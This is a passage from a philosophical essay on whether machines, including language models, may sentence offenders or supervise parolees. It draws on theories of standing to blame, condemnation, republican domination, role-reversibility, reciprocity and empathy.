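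### What gives someone standing

Todd (2019), in *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, argues that standing comes from commitment to the value that the wrongdoer violated. A committed person endorses the value and has at least some motivation to act on it. Todd imagines two commanders at a Nazi death camp, Steffen and Jonas, who each order a guard to sound the alarm if prisoners escape. The guard obeys, and the prisoners die. Steffen wanted this to happen, so he can't condemn the guard for it. Jonas is secretly sabotaging the camp and chose this guard as the one most likely to stay silent. He can blame the guard, although he gave the same order as Steffen. Todd concludes that complicity removes standing only when it reveals a lack of commitment, just as hypocrisy does. (Todd treats meddling separately, as a limit on expressing blame and not on feeling it.)

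Ordinary judgments seem to follow a similar pattern. *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame* found in its experiments that a person's moral commitment is a key part of whether others see them as having standing to blame.

Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller base standing on equality instead. They think a hypocrite, by blaming others but exempting himself, rejects the equality that gave him a right to blame anyone. Todd objects that their view would also deny this right to a punctual woman who scolds one colleague for late replies and lets another off. Todd thinks she still has the right to blame, even though she uses it unfairly.

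Commitment may not be enough to give a court standing. A judge in Peru may care deeply about honesty, but she can't try a Norwegian for picking a pocket in Oslo. According to Long's *Responsibility, Authority, and the Community of Moral Agents*, the legal philosopher Antony Duff holds that people can call someone to account under criminal law only if they already share a community with her. In domestic law they are fellow citizens, and in international criminal law fellow human beings.

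Some philosophers think that everyone has standing to blame, even hypocrites and meddlers. Others keep the concept but give it a smaller role. Yaure argues in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter* that challenging a critic's standing starts a conversation that helps both sides understand the alleged wrong, and that the critic's own record matters only as a proxy. A program that can discuss a burglary intelligently might take part in such a conversation.

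### Whether a machine lacks standing or cannot lose it

A sentencing program has never burgled a house or encouraged anyone else to, so nobody can call it a hypocrite or an accomplice. This isn't necessarily an advantage over human judges, because a smoke alarm has also never broken a rule, and it isn't committed to any.

On Todd's account, a fixed-rule system that converts offences into prison terms has no standing to blame, because it doesn't endorse anything. More sophisticated systems are harder to classify. Altehenger, Menges and Schulte argue that the behaviour of some AI systems can show "quality of will", roughly good or ill will, and that such systems can therefore be blameworthy. If a system can show ill will towards people, another could presumably show concern for the victims of burglary, and that is much of what commitment requires. But a system that could gain standing this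 way could also lose it. If it condemned a fraudster while deceiving its own users, he could fairly accuse it of hypocrisy.

Membership of the community seems a bigger obstacle, since no program is a citizen, but it isn't clear that a judge has to be one. Suppose a small island state hires a judge from abroad, and she sentences a burglar. She is neither his victim nor his fellow citizen, but she sentences him in the name of people who are his fellow citizens. Mendlow, in *The Moral Ambiguity of Public Prosecution*, points out that the state claims exclusive standing to call offenders to account even for wrongs against individuals, and leaves the victims as witnesses or bystanders. So the standing in a criminal court seems to belong to the political community, and the judge exercises it on the community's behalf. Perhaps a program could do the same.

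If a program sentenced offenders on the community's behalf, it would inherit the community's faults. Duff and the philosopher Gary Watson both worry that a state which leaves people in unjust poverty is partly responsible for the crimes that poverty makes more likely, and so may lose its standing to condemn them. A government could not escape this charge by having a blameless program pronounce the sentence.

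### Punishment as condemnation

A parking fine and a fine for theft might both be $200. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that only the fine for theft is a punishment in the full sense, because it also expresses condemnation. *Punishment as Language* quotes him as calling punishment "a conventional device" for expressing resentment, indignation and disapproval. Feinberg distinguished this condemnation from "hard treatment", the unpleasant part of punishment, although in practice the two go together, and imprisonment may itself express the condemnation.

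Feinberg's theory of punishment is expressive, while Duff's is communicative. You can express anger alone in your car, but communicating it requires someone who can understand you and answer back. Duff thinks that sentencing an offender is a way of addressing him as a member of the community, telling him that what he did was wrong, and inviting him to accept this and make amends. In *Penal Coercion and the Apology Ritual*, he bases this account on what citizens of a political community owe one another more than on the morality of private relationships.

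According to Bennett (2021), a state that punishes people to censure them claims "moral oversight", a power to decide, within limits, which moral failings citizens must answer for and can be officially censured for. This goes beyond a right to be obeyed. Bennett argues that if criminal justice is there to censure people, the state's legitimacy depends on whether it can justify its claim to this power.

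These theories suggest an argument for the human requirement:

1. To sentence someone is to condemn him as well as to burden him.
2. Only a being that can regard an act as wrong can condemn it.
3. A program can't regard anything as wrong.
4. So a program can't sentence anyone. It can only impose burdens, as a speed camera does.

Altehenger and colleagues give some reason to doubt the third step, but even if it is true, the conclusion doesn't follow. If a king banishes a traitor and sends a herald who doesn't understand the language of the decree, the king has still condemned the traitor. Somebody has to condemn the offender, but it needn't be whoever delivers the sentence or works out its length. Feinberg's definition allows this, because the attitudes that punishment expresses may belong to the people "in whose name" the authority punishes. To exclude machines, the argument also needs the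 premise that the public can condemn an offender only through a person who judges his particular case.

### Two judges, one sentence

The philosopher Isaac Taylor defends something close to this premise with a story about two judges. Judge Judy considers everything relevant to a case and decides on a sentence. Judge Joe has decided always to impose whatever sentence an algorithm recommends. Both sentence a burglar to 14 months and explain in the same words that he did wrong. Taylor thinks that only Judy's sentencing condemns the burglar.

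His main reason is that people must control what they express. A judge has this control if she has the power to decide and is willing to use it, and Joe is no longer willing. If he gives one burglar 14 months and another 20, the difference can't express an opinion that the second crime was worse, because he hasn't formed one. The person in control must also be entitled to speak for the political community. If a private company designed the algorithm, the company determined the sentence, though perhaps nobody did if the algorithm learned from data.

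Isaac Taylor therefore proposes a principle of "meaningful public control", which requires that people with standing to act for the political community remain morally responsible for every sentencing decision. The principle applies even if algorithms become as capable as judges, and even if they only advise. It restricts how people may build sentencing algorithms but doesn't ban them. It might even permit a program if a legislature had debated and approved every weight in it, so the principle is weaker than a requirement that a human decide each case.

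The philosopher Jesper Ryberg rejects the argument in *Punishment and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which considers when a "robojudge" should replace human judges. He first asks why sentencing needs to condemn the offender, when the conviction and the prison term may already do so. Someone who values condemnation for its effects, such as restoring a victim's self-respect, would have to show that sentencing adds to these effects, and weigh this against the benefits of algorithms, which might include more consistent sentences. Someone who thinks offenders deserve condemnation could say that the burglar gets it by serving his term.

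Ryberg also argues that Joe does condemn the burglar. Judges often feel nothing about a petty theft, or pity the thief, and their sentences still condemn. Joe knows what the burglar did, so he may well be indignant. A sentence also need not reflect the judge's own reasoning and values, since some shoplifters receive fixed fines, and some American judges impose mandatory sentences that they oppose. Finally, Ryberg argues that a president's apology to a minority the state has mistreated would be no less genuine if an algorithm calculated their compensation.

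Ryberg is right that condemnation doesn't depend on a judge's feelings, but the fixed fine is a weaker example. A legislature decided what shoplifting deserves, so the fine expresses the legislators' judgement, even if not the judge's. When a program has learned to sentence from data, its sentences may not express anyone's judgement.

The comparison with an apology has a similar weakness. Compensation measures a loss, and an algorithm can calculate it correctly whatever the president thinks. But many expressive theorists hold that the length of a sentence determines how strongly it condemns. A closer comparison would be a president who let a program choose between "we regret" and "we are deeply ashamed". The victims would still have an apology, but they could reasonably doubt that the stronger phrase meant anything.

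Joe can therefore condemn the burglary, but he can't use the number of months to say how bad it was. This is a smaller loss than Isaac Taylor supposes. The legislature could also remedy it, without having a judge deliberate over every case, by deciding how serious each kind of burglary is and requiring the program to follow its scale.

### Leaving only the amount to the machine

Courts could divide the work among a jury that convicts a burglar, a judge who tells him on the public's behalf that he did wrong, and a program that sets the number of months he serves. Whether this works depends on what the program measures. Suppose two men commit equally serious burglaries, and the program gives the first 14 months and the second 20 because people like the second man reoffend more often. If months express blame, the second man has received six extra months of condemnation for a crime that was no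 worse. The program would have to base the part of the sentence that expresses blame on seriousness alone, and the state would need a separate justification for any time added to prevent crime. The same is true when a human judge lengthens a sentence because of a risk score.

Du Bois-Pedain gives a reason to think that setting the amount of punishment can't be separated from the rest of sentencing. She argues that a sentence sets reasonable terms, on the community's behalf, for continuing its relations with the offender, and that the trial judge needs enough discretion to find them. A woman who takes her husband back after an affair would hardly ask a program to set the conditions, because choosing them is part of taking him back.

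But a state, unlike a spouse, already sets many of these terms by general rules, such as how long a conviction stays on someone's record. Like Cox's objection to settling too much in advance, du Bois-Pedain's point is a stronger objection to rigid rules than to machines. To exclude a language model that can respond to unusual facts, she would need to show that someone must personally offer the terms to the offender, as the wife does.

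### Criminal law without blame

All these arguments assume that blaming is part of a criminal court's job. Lacey and Pickard deny this in *Why Standing to Blame May be Lost*. They think philosophers have wrongly modelled the criminal court on one person blaming another, when its real purpose is to regulate behaviour and reduce harm.

In one of their examples, a parent leaves a boy in charge of his younger sister and tells him to send her to her room if she misbehaves. He provokes her until she starts throwing things, so he has no standing to condemn her. But he can still send her to her room, and the parent would be doubly angry if he let her wreck the house because he had "lost his standing". Similarly, a therapist who misuses drugs would be a hypocrite if she condemned a client for doing the same, but she can still challenge him to take responsibility for his drug use, because that is her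 job.

Lacey and Pickard distinguish detached from affective blame. Detached blame is the judgement that someone meets the conditions for liability, and a conviction has to include it. Affective blame adds hostile emotions such as contempt, and condemns the person's character. Lacey and Pickard want courts to avoid affective blame because it makes people harder to help. In therapy, clients who feel blamed in this way tend to lose trust and hope, and some cling to an identity as outsiders. Lacey and Pickard also point out that modern legal systems already punish some offences without proof of fault, which makes more sense as regulation than as blame. On their view, a state can't lose its standing to blame offenders, because blaming them isn't its job. It can still lack the authority to hold them to account if it is illegitimate, for example because it is authoritarian.

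Their argument is about unjust states, but it also supports the case for machine sentencing. If sentencing doesn't involve affective blame, a machine's inability to feel contempt doesn't disqualify it and might even be an advantage. A program could make the detached judgement that a burglar is liable, but it would need authority to act on that judgement. It would have to get that authority from someone, as the boy got his from his parent.

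But Lacey and Pickard describe what criminal law should be, and most existing courts fall short of it. A burglar who can't find work after his release because of his conviction faces a stigma that goes beyond detached judgement. As long as convictions carry this stigma, a court can't defend machine sentencing by claiming to blame no one. Lacey and Pickard's therapeutic model also relies on what they call a genuine relationship between two people. A system built on this model could let a program choose the sentence, but it would still need humans to work with the offender while he serves it.

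### Thomsen's case for automated sentencing

If condemnation doesn't require a human to set the sentence, it matters whether humans or programs set sentences more justly. Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, argues that a well-designed program would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do, and that we have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest. So, other things being equal, we ought to use the program.

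Thomsen wants people to write the program from a theory of just sentencing, which specifies the factors that matter and how much, rather than train it on past sentences. Machine learning works well when the examples include the right answer, as weather records do for rain, but courts have probably punished many people too harshly, and a program trained on their decisions would do the same. A program written from the theory would combine the factors more reliably than a judge can, and without her randomness.

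If a program set sentences, prosecutors would still choose the charge, which can make a large difference to the sentence, and a judge would still tell the program whether there were mitigating circumstances. In 2020 Thomsen couldn't conceive of a plausible system that didn't need substantial involvement from judges. A language model can now read a plea for leniency and assess whether it describes a mitigating circumstance, so keeping a judge for this task needs to be justified.

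Thomsen's conclusion holds only if other things are equal. He rejects the objections that automated sentencing would invade privacy, lack transparency or be biased, but the loss of condemnation would also make other things unequal. He also treats the just sentence as a quantity that a method can approximate more or less closely. Duff could reply that 14 months in a cell is not the just sentence, even if the number is right, when nobody tells the burglar why he deserves it.

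Thomsen himself doubts that we should try automated sentencing in practice. He worries about penal populism, in which politicians win votes by promising harsher punishment. A government that wants longer sentences for burglary now has to get thousands of judges to impose them, but with a sentencing program it could change one number. This is also awkward for Isaac Taylor's principle, because the more directly the public controls the scale of punishments, the easier that change becomes.

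### Which theories of punishment need a human

Theories of punishment disagree about what a sentence is for, and so about where a human is needed:

| Theory | What a sentence is for | Where it needs a human |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Preventing crime | Nowhere, if the program prevents crime at least as well |
| Retribution as deserved hardship | Making the offender suffer as much as he deserves | Nowhere, if the program gets the amount right |
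| Regulation (Lacey and Pickard) | Holding people to account and changing their behaviour | Perhaps in the work with the offender after sentencing |
| Expressive (Feinberg) | Expressing the public's condemnation | Among the public, who must hold the attitudes that the sentence expresses |
| Communicative (Duff) | Calling a fellow citizen to answer for a wrong | In the exchange with the offender |

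Many modern retributivists think that offenders deserve censure and not just hardship, so for them the expressive or communicative answer applies.

Duff's theory gives humans the largest role, because communication has to go both ways. If the burglar apologizes after his sentence and only a program hears him, his apology hasn't reached anyone he wronged. But Duff also holds that offenders are accountable to their fellow citizens, not to the court that tries them. The victim, or an official who represents the public, could listen and reply to the burglar while a program set the length of his sentence. A human judge who reads out the sentence without paying attention to the burglar also fails to communicate with him in the way Duff requires.

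## Equality, domination and being ruled by algorithms

Suppose Dana is on parole, and her parole officer can send her back to prison whenever he decides that she isn't cooperating. He is a decent man and has never done this without a good reason. Even so, Dana laughs at his jokes, thanks him for things she is entitled to, and says nothing when he turns up an hour late. She minds that so much of her life depends on what he happens to want, even though she has no complaint about any decision he has made.

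Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that handing the work of officials to machines would make people freer and more equal, although one might expect this worry to get worse if a machine had the officer's power. If they are right, freedom and equality count against human deciders, even though both values seem to favour them.

### Having a master and having a superior

The philosopher Philip Pettit takes his idea of freedom from ancient Rome. A slave with an indulgent master, or *dominus*, might do as he liked, but only because his master let him. Pettit and other "republicans" (the name has nothing to do with the American party) conclude that the slave was unfree even if his master never interfered with him.

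Pettit (2026) says in *Domination and Subordination* that an agent dominates someone in a choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with another (for example, by attaching a penalty to it), or misrepresenting it through deceit or manipulation. So domination requires an agent, a capacity to interfere, and a lack of control over how the agent uses it. Dana's officer meets all three conditions, however kind he is.

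Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects people's basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. The law protects these liberties well enough when people can look one another in the eye without having good reason for fear or deference, but Dana has good reason for both.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the more basic complaint is about rank. On his view, everyone has a claim not to rank below another person, as lower castes rank below higher ones. As Pettit summarizes this view, you can be someone's inferior because he has power over you, because he has more power over other people than you do, or because others show him more regard for no good reason. The inequality is less objectionable if it is brief, limited or easy to escape. Kolodny also thinks only an individual human being can be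 your superior, so it makes no sense to say that you rank below a state or a company, though you can rank below the officials through whom a state acts.

Either of these complaints can apply without the other. An aristocrat with no legal power over you may still outrank you if everyone bows to him and ignores you. A company that can evict you at will dominates you, even though you and the company have no ranks to compare.

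### How a machine could make people freer

Sparks and Jayaram use both accounts to argue for automation:

1. Only an agent with a will can dominate people, and only a person can be their superior.
2. Officials who apply the law have discretion, which lets them dominate the people they deal with and stand above them.
3. An automated system has no will and no social rank.
4. So replacing official discretion with an automated system reduces both domination and hierarchy.

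The second step is a problem for anyone who thinks the rule of law is enough. Someone has to apply the laws, and whoever does has choices to make. Police officers, for example, may search people on "reasonable suspicion". The standard is vague, so the authorities often defer to the officer's own opinion of whether he met it.

Pettit has argued that such discretion is harmless under certain conditions. People must be able to contest decisions and have abuses punished, officials must be trustworthy by local standards, citizens must have equal influence over the law, and the law must rest on reasons that everyone can accept. A person who dislikes a decision can then attribute it to "tough luck" instead of someone's ill will. Sparks and Jayaram reply that a person searched by the police against her will is still subject to an officer's choice, even if the officer means well. They also point out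 that trust in the police is hard to secure. Pettit might answer that somebody has to apply the law, but that is no longer true if a program can apply it.

If a program replaced Dana's officer and checked only whether she attended her appointments, passed her drug tests and stayed in the county, she could read the rules in advance and plan around them. Whether she laughed at anything would not affect the result.

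Much of this improvement comes from the rules, since a human officer with the same checklist would also have little discretion. But he could still lie about a drug test or ignore a friend's missed appointment. Sparks and Jayaram draw on the legal philosopher Paul Gowder, who thinks the rule of law promotes equality partly by requiring officials to interpret the rules in good faith. An official who twists a rule for his own ends claims extra power over everyone else. A program may interpret a rule badly, but it can't abuse the rule in this way because it has no ends of its own.

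Sparks and Jayaram base their argument about rank on Kolodny's remarks about old laws. When living people make a law, some may gain more influence over it than others and so become their superiors. Laws inherited from earlier generations, which Kolodny calls rule by the "dead hand of the past", carry less of this risk because we have no continuing social relations with the dead. A lottery is similar because nobody has any influence over the result, so everyone's influence is equal. The dead can't enforce their laws, but Sparks and Jayaram think a program could do it for them, and nobody is the social inferior of a program either.

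This comparison leaves out the living people who decide whether to keep an old law. A legislature that can repeal a law has power over everyone who lives under that law, even if the people who wrote it died two centuries ago. Similarly, a living person decides whether to keep Dana's program running and can change what it checks.

### The people behind the program

Perhaps the program only carries out the will of the people who built or bought it. Sparks and Jayaram first reply that being subject to someone's general rule is better than being subject to his decision about you in particular. They cite the republican Frank Lovett, who observes that people living under public rules know what to expect and needn't seek favour from the powerful. But many republicans want more, since a tyrant can also publish rules. Sparks and Jayaram therefore add three conditions: the people's representatives,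 or those they delegate to, must adopt the system; citizens must be able to contest its decisions; and those decisions must depend only on factors that everyone can accept. They concede that a bank's lending algorithm could fail all three and would then only carry out the bankers' will.

Pettit distinguishes a state's discriminatory power, which lets it treat individuals as it likes without having to treat like cases alike, from its discretionary power to choose which uniform laws to impose on everyone. A program with fixed, public rules takes most of the discriminatory power away from front-line officials, but it leaves the discretionary power in place and may concentrate it. Suppose a state has 500 parole officers, each of whom can make life miserable for the 60 people they supervise. If a program replaces all the officers, whoever sets its rules has power over all 30,000 people but can't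 easily single out any one of them.

Müller (2023) makes a similar point about rank in *Political Equality and Algorithmic Rule*. Algorithmic rules may make government more predictable and less discriminatory, but they only limit how some people can use power over others. The people who deploy the systems still have that power. Dana may therefore rank below the minister who chose the program, even though she no longer ranks below her parole officer.

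The argument for automation is therefore much stronger for public programs under effective control than for private ones. *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that advertising and social media algorithms can influence people's thoughts and behaviour without their noticing, and that users have limited power over these algorithms. Pettit counts manipulation as a form of interference, so on his definition a company that can manipulate its users at will dominates them, even though software does the manipulating.

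### Domination without a dominator

Other philosophers reject the first step of the argument because they think people can be dominated without an agent who dominates them. Dorothea Gädeke imagines a mugger in a park in a sexist society. He could overpower a man as easily as a woman, but she thinks he dominates only women. If he attacked a man, the authorities would punish him, so his power over men doesn't reflect any difference in standing. Gädeke thinks the laws and norms that give women a lower standing dominate them whether or not there is a mugger in the park. Pettit, however, thinks a mugger can dominate anyone he has the opportunity to rob.

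If Gädeke is right, removing human wills from government doesn't remove domination. If a computer registered people's castes and enforced the caste rules without error or favour, nobody would be subject to a clerk's discretion, but the lower castes would be just as subordinate as before.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives a less fanciful example. In some warehouses, algorithms set people's workloads and cut their hours or even dismiss them if they fall short of standards that the algorithms generate. The workers typically have no way to contest this. Most republicans would say that the company dominates the workers through the algorithm, a position that the philosopher Rafeeq Hasan calls the "facilitation view". Someone with Gädeke's outlook might say that the whole arrangement dominates them, including the economic conditions that make it hard to refuse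 such a job. On either view, the workers are still dominated when the decisions are automated. The disagreement matters more for the remedy, because controlling the company might satisfy Pettit but leave workers with no better job to move to.

*Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2025) argues that AI systems dominate all citizens of modern digital societies, because people's basic liberties increasingly depend on these systems and weak regulation means that nobody can hold the systems to account. In a dissertation, Maas applies the same idea to core sectors such as healthcare. Maas follows Pettit's account of domination, which requires the dominator to be an agent, and a program that sorts hospital patients isn't obviously one. The claim is easier to defend if the dominating agents are the companies and agencies that run such programs unchecked. The claim could also be about structures,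 since Maas traces the problem to an "innovation-friendly" approach to regulation and the socio-economic structures behind it.

A theory that finds domination everywhere risks making it seem unavoidable, and there would be little point in complaining about something nobody could avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of "cheap domination". Maas can reply that domination through AI is avoidable, because governments could regulate AI more effectively.

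Sparks and Jayaram respond to the structural objection by arguing that a program can also help with social equality, because its designers can restrict it to acceptable factors more reliably than anyone can restrict a human. This is true of a fixed rule but less true of a system that learns from data, given the experiments in which language models responded to an applicant's religion without mentioning it. A program that learned from the records of prejudiced parole officers might send more people from Dana's neighbourhood back to prison, even though nobody now wants it to.

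Pettit can recognise this as an injustice without calling the program a dominator. He thinks people left badly off by nature or a new technology may have no offender to blame, but can still complain to the state because it can put things right. Dana's neighbours could make the same complaint whether the state used the program or the officers, so the structural objection gives no general reason to prefer humans. It does show that a society can remain just as unequal after automation has removed every official's whim.

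### When the machine is an agent

Sparks and Jayaram also assume that automated systems have no will. In a footnote on whether it makes sense to blame a machine, they mention highly advanced AI with "something equivalent to a will", but set it aside as remote from their concerns. The assumption is much less secure now than when they published the article in January 2022.

*AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* describes systems in which a language model acts as the "executive center", determining which other components to use, when to repeat an action and which path to follow. It calls them agents in the textbook sense because they pursue a goal in an environment they perceive and get feedback from. Whether they are agents in any deeper sense is still disputed. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, say that AI development increasingly draws on systems' capacity to act on the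 world and to act on or with other agents. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, go further and argue that certain advanced systems no longer function only as instruments.

Pettit's own test for agency is fairly easy to pass. A system is an agent if it can reliably achieve a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. He doesn't mention consciousness. Some agents are "plan-taking", like a team of lifeguards with a set response to each of a few emergencies. Others are "plan-making", like a local council that works out how to deal with whatever danger comes up. Pettit thinks both sorts can dominate people.

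Suppose Dana's state replaces the three-item checklist with a language model whose goal is to prevent reoffending. It reads reports about her, orders drug tests, moves her curfew and decides when to recall her to prison. It is arguably a plan-making agent by Pettit's test. He also says an agent can dominate only if it is aware of its power, and the model at least has a description of what it may do to her. If it can set her curfew as it sees fit and nobody checks, it has the kind of discretion that Sparks and Jayaram object to in a police officer.

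An agent can dominate people even when it only pursues a goal that someone else gave it. The council hires the lifeguards and gives them their goal, but Pettit says that they would still dominate swimmers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. Similarly, the fact that the state gave the model its goal doesn't show that any domination is the state's alone.

So the case for automation is strongest where the machine exercises the least judgement. A checklist can't dominate Dana, but it also can't take into account that she missed an appointment because her son was in hospital. A model that can do so has the flexibility that Cox wants in a judge, but that flexibility could also allow it to dominate her. Making the model kind wouldn't solve this problem, just as having an indulgent master didn't make a slave free. Preventing domination would require control over how the model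 uses its power, which Pettit also requires for human officials.

Kolodny's complaint gives a different result. If only an individual human can be someone's superior, Dana doesn't rank below the model, however much power it has, so she could have a master without having a superior. That may comfort a person who hates deferring to her neighbours, but it would do little for someone whose main fear is going back to prison.

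### Judges who could be defendants

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make another argument from equality in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They expect machines to outperform humans eventually, so they want a defence of human judgement that doesn't depend on accuracy. They propose that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be exposed to the same kind of decision themselves. This idea, which they call role-reversibility, goes back to Aristotle, who described democracy as ruling and being ruled in turn.

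Brennan-Marquez and Henderson take the criminal jury as their model. A juror who convicts a driver of causing a death knows that she drives too and could be the defendant next year. She can think "there but for the grace of God", and the driver can see the verdict as a rule that citizens impose on themselves. Because a machine doesn't face the prospect of being a defendant, they conclude that a legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

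A reviewer on Jotwell, where legal scholars recommend one another's work, adds that some of the strongest interest in automated judgments of guilt comes from authoritarian legal systems, which place the authorities above the citizens they judge. This is a fair warning about who might want robot judges, but a democracy could have better reasons for wanting them.

The condition about robot defendants doesn't permanently rule out machines as judges, since it depends on exposure to judgment and not on biology. But being punishable isn't enough to meet it. If courts tried robots and punished them by restoring an earlier version of their software, a robot judge could be punished and still not understand what it was sending Dana back to. It would need to have something to lose that was comparable to her freedom.

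Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve in other ways. The ideal may then be necessary only while humans are the judges. Sparks and Jayaram describe one of its traditional purposes, which is to restrain rulers. People who may have to live under their own decisions have a reason not to make them harsh. A checklist has no self-interest to restrain, and its designers could be restrained directly, for instance by letting a panel that includes former prisoners veto its penalties.

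Ebrahimi Afrouzi would be right if restraint were the only purpose of role-reversibility, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson also think it turns judgment into a form of self-rule. A program wouldn't achieve that just by being lenient. The public might achieve it by adopting a program that applies to everyone, since each voter who approves the parole rules could end up on parole. Dana would then have a reversible relationship with the public, even if not with the machine. Whether this is enough depends on why the individual judge, rather than the people she acts for, should be the one who could face such a decision.

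Many human judges also have little prospect of changing places with the people they judge. Judges often serve for decades, and Sparks and Jayaram note that many of them decide the fate of people much less fortunate than themselves, in situations they are unlikely ever to face. An immigration judge who was born a citizen will probably never face deportation, and a juvenile court judge is too old to be tried there. If legitimate authority required a real prospect of changing places, much of what human officials do would be illegitimate.

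Perhaps it is enough that the judge and the defendant could have had each other's lives. Sparks and Jayaram reply with a society that picks a few children at random and makes them rulers for life, with wide discretion over the law. Anyone could have been a ruler, but that hardly makes their decisions democratic. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can say that role-reversibility comes in degrees and that this society has very little of it. The trouble is that most courts and offices don't have much of it either. Their argument is a good reason to keep juries, but a weak reason to insist that Dana's parole officer be human. (In a later article, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that role-reversibility makes room for mercy, which they think nobody can automate.)

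### Someone to resent

Sparks and Jayaram admit that their conclusion leaves them uneasy. They suspect that anyone who imagines a machine sending them to prison will feel that something is wrong, even if the sentence is just. Republicans and egalitarians have trouble explaining this feeling because they concentrate on ending bad relationships and say less about which good ones a society needs.

Their explanation is that officials and citizens should be able to judge each other. An officer evaluates Dana, and she can evaluate him in return. In a caste system, members of the upper castes judge those below them, who aren't supposed to judge them back. This differs from the question of whether a court has standing to blame an offender, because here the citizen does the blaming.

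Some of these judgments are what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, which respond to the good or ill will that someone shows us. You can criticise a program for getting your case wrong, but it makes little sense to resent it if it has no will. Similarly, when a clerk is only following rules, people can complain about the decision but have nobody at the counter to blame. They could blame whoever designed the rules, but the further a designer is from a particular decision, the more easily he can say he didn't foresee it.

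Sparks and Jayaram think this matters partly because resentment gives people influence. Human officials generally don't like being blamed, so they have a reason to listen. Officials have more political power than the citizens they serve, but they are also answerable to those citizens' moral judgment, so each side is vulnerable to the other. Sparks and Jayaram imagine a marriage in which the partners share decisions fairly and can contest them, but aren't ready to blame each other or accept blame. Such a marriage seems to lack something important. They concede that a society isn't much like a marriage, and that being able to criticise a machine may be enough.

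Dana's case shows a further weakness in the argument. She can resent her parole officer, but she can't safely show it while he can send her back to prison at will. She will go on laughing at his jokes, and her resentment will have no influence. People can influence officials by blaming them only when it is safe to do so, which requires that the officials' power already be under control. Many people would gladly give up the chance to resent a parole officer if it meant they didn't have to please him.

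AI agents complicate this argument too. Sparks and Jayaram set aside machines with a will, but concede in a footnote that it could make sense to blame them. So a model with enough of a will to dominate Dana might also be a suitable target for her resentment. That wouldn't necessarily give her any influence over it, because the model could correctly recognise her resentment and not mind. Some human officials don't mind being blamed either, but there is at least a fair chance that a human will.

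### Reciprocity

Tasioulas describes what citizens and officials share as reciprocity, which he bases on reasoning instead of resentment. Citizens consult the law in deciding what to do, and officials consult the same law in deciding how to treat them, so each side uses its reason and recognises that the other does too. In a trial, for example, the parties argue that they acted lawfully, and the judge answers them in her ruling. They do this as fellow human beings and usually also as members of the same political community.

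Tasioulas believes that reciprocity is valuable even when the court gets the law wrong, unless its decisions are systematically wrong or the law is grossly unjust. Appealing to reciprocity also avoids the problem with resentment. At a hearing, Dana can argue that she did cooperate without having to make anyone feel bad about accusing her.

Tasioulas thinks a machine can't take part in this exchange because it lacks rational autonomy. It may be very good at finding ways to reach a goal, but it can't ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. That describes a checklist or a risk score well, but it applies less clearly to a language model, which can follow Dana's argument, answer it, and set out the case against the goal it was given. Tasioulas would say that this isn't the same as committing oneself to the law because one sees reason to, and the model's fluent replies don't prove him wrong. But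 the model can at least reply, which the scores that courts used to rely on could not do.

Critics also complain that Tasioulas compares machines with ideal judges, when many real hearings contain little dialogue. He answers that human adjudication always includes the possibility of a real exchange, so people can reasonably hope for one in a way they couldn't with a machine. This hope has some value, because a state can act on it by giving officials more time and training. It is worth much less to Dana if her hearing lasts four minutes and the official hasn't opened her file, and less still if the state has no plans to change this.

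Tasioulas would weigh reciprocity against a machine's advantages case by case. For parole, this could mean using the checklist for routine supervision, where an officer's discretion mostly gives people a reason to flatter him, and holding a proper hearing before anyone goes back to prison. The person conducting the hearing would still have discretion, but Sparks and Jayaram think automating even one stage of a decision makes people less dependent on officials. Dana would no longer have to keep her officer happy every week.

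## Empathy, mercy and the weight of judging

Suppose Dana gets her hearing. She missed three appointments and told her parole officer that she had been ill, when she was with her son in hospital. The rules allow the official who hears the case to send her back to prison for 90 days. Many people would say that whoever decides this needs empathy, and that a machine has none. "Empathy" refers to several abilities, and a fair decision may need some of them more than others.

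### Understanding, feeling and caring

Understanding what someone thinks and feels, which psychologists call cognitive empathy or perspective-taking, is different from sharing the feeling, and both are different from caring about the person's welfare. A con artist may understand his victim's hopes well and not care what happens to her. A baby who cries because another baby is crying shares the distress without understanding it. A nurse can be devoted to a patient without feeling his pain, and may do her job better as a result.

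The official needs understanding to make sense of Dana's lie. On paper, she seems to have lied to hide drug use. Someone who sees the situation as Dana did will realise that she was afraid of her officer and didn't expect him to believe the truth. This doesn't seem to require any feeling. A program that correctly identifies why Dana lied gives her what she needed from this ability, and researchers can test its accuracy on cases where they already know the motive.

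Feeling might help the official weigh hardship. Pasquale's point about felt experience applies, since someone who had never been frightened might know that prison frightens people without grasping how bad that is. But officials constantly weigh hardships they have never felt. Few have been to prison, and a male judge can learn what it is like to give birth in custody only from women who have done it. A language model also has to rely on what people report. The official may still have an advantage, because if she winces at the thought of the boy coming home to an empty flat, she has a reason to doubt a calculation that treats 90 days as a minor penalty.

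Caring leads a tired official to open the file at the end of the day and ask one more question. A program doesn't get tired, so it might be just as thorough without caring. But Dana may also want to matter to whoever decides her case, and she can't get that from a thorough review if nobody cares. This could be the non-instrumental good that a defender of the human requirement needs to identify.

### Bias in empathy

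Feeling what others feel can also make decisions worse. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom argues that this kind of empathy favors people who are near, attractive or similar to us and neglects everyone else. He describes an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which participants heard about a girl with a fatal illness who was waiting for treatment. They could move her ahead of children with a stronger claim. About a third of those told to stay objective moved her, compared with about three-quarters of those told to imagine how she felt.

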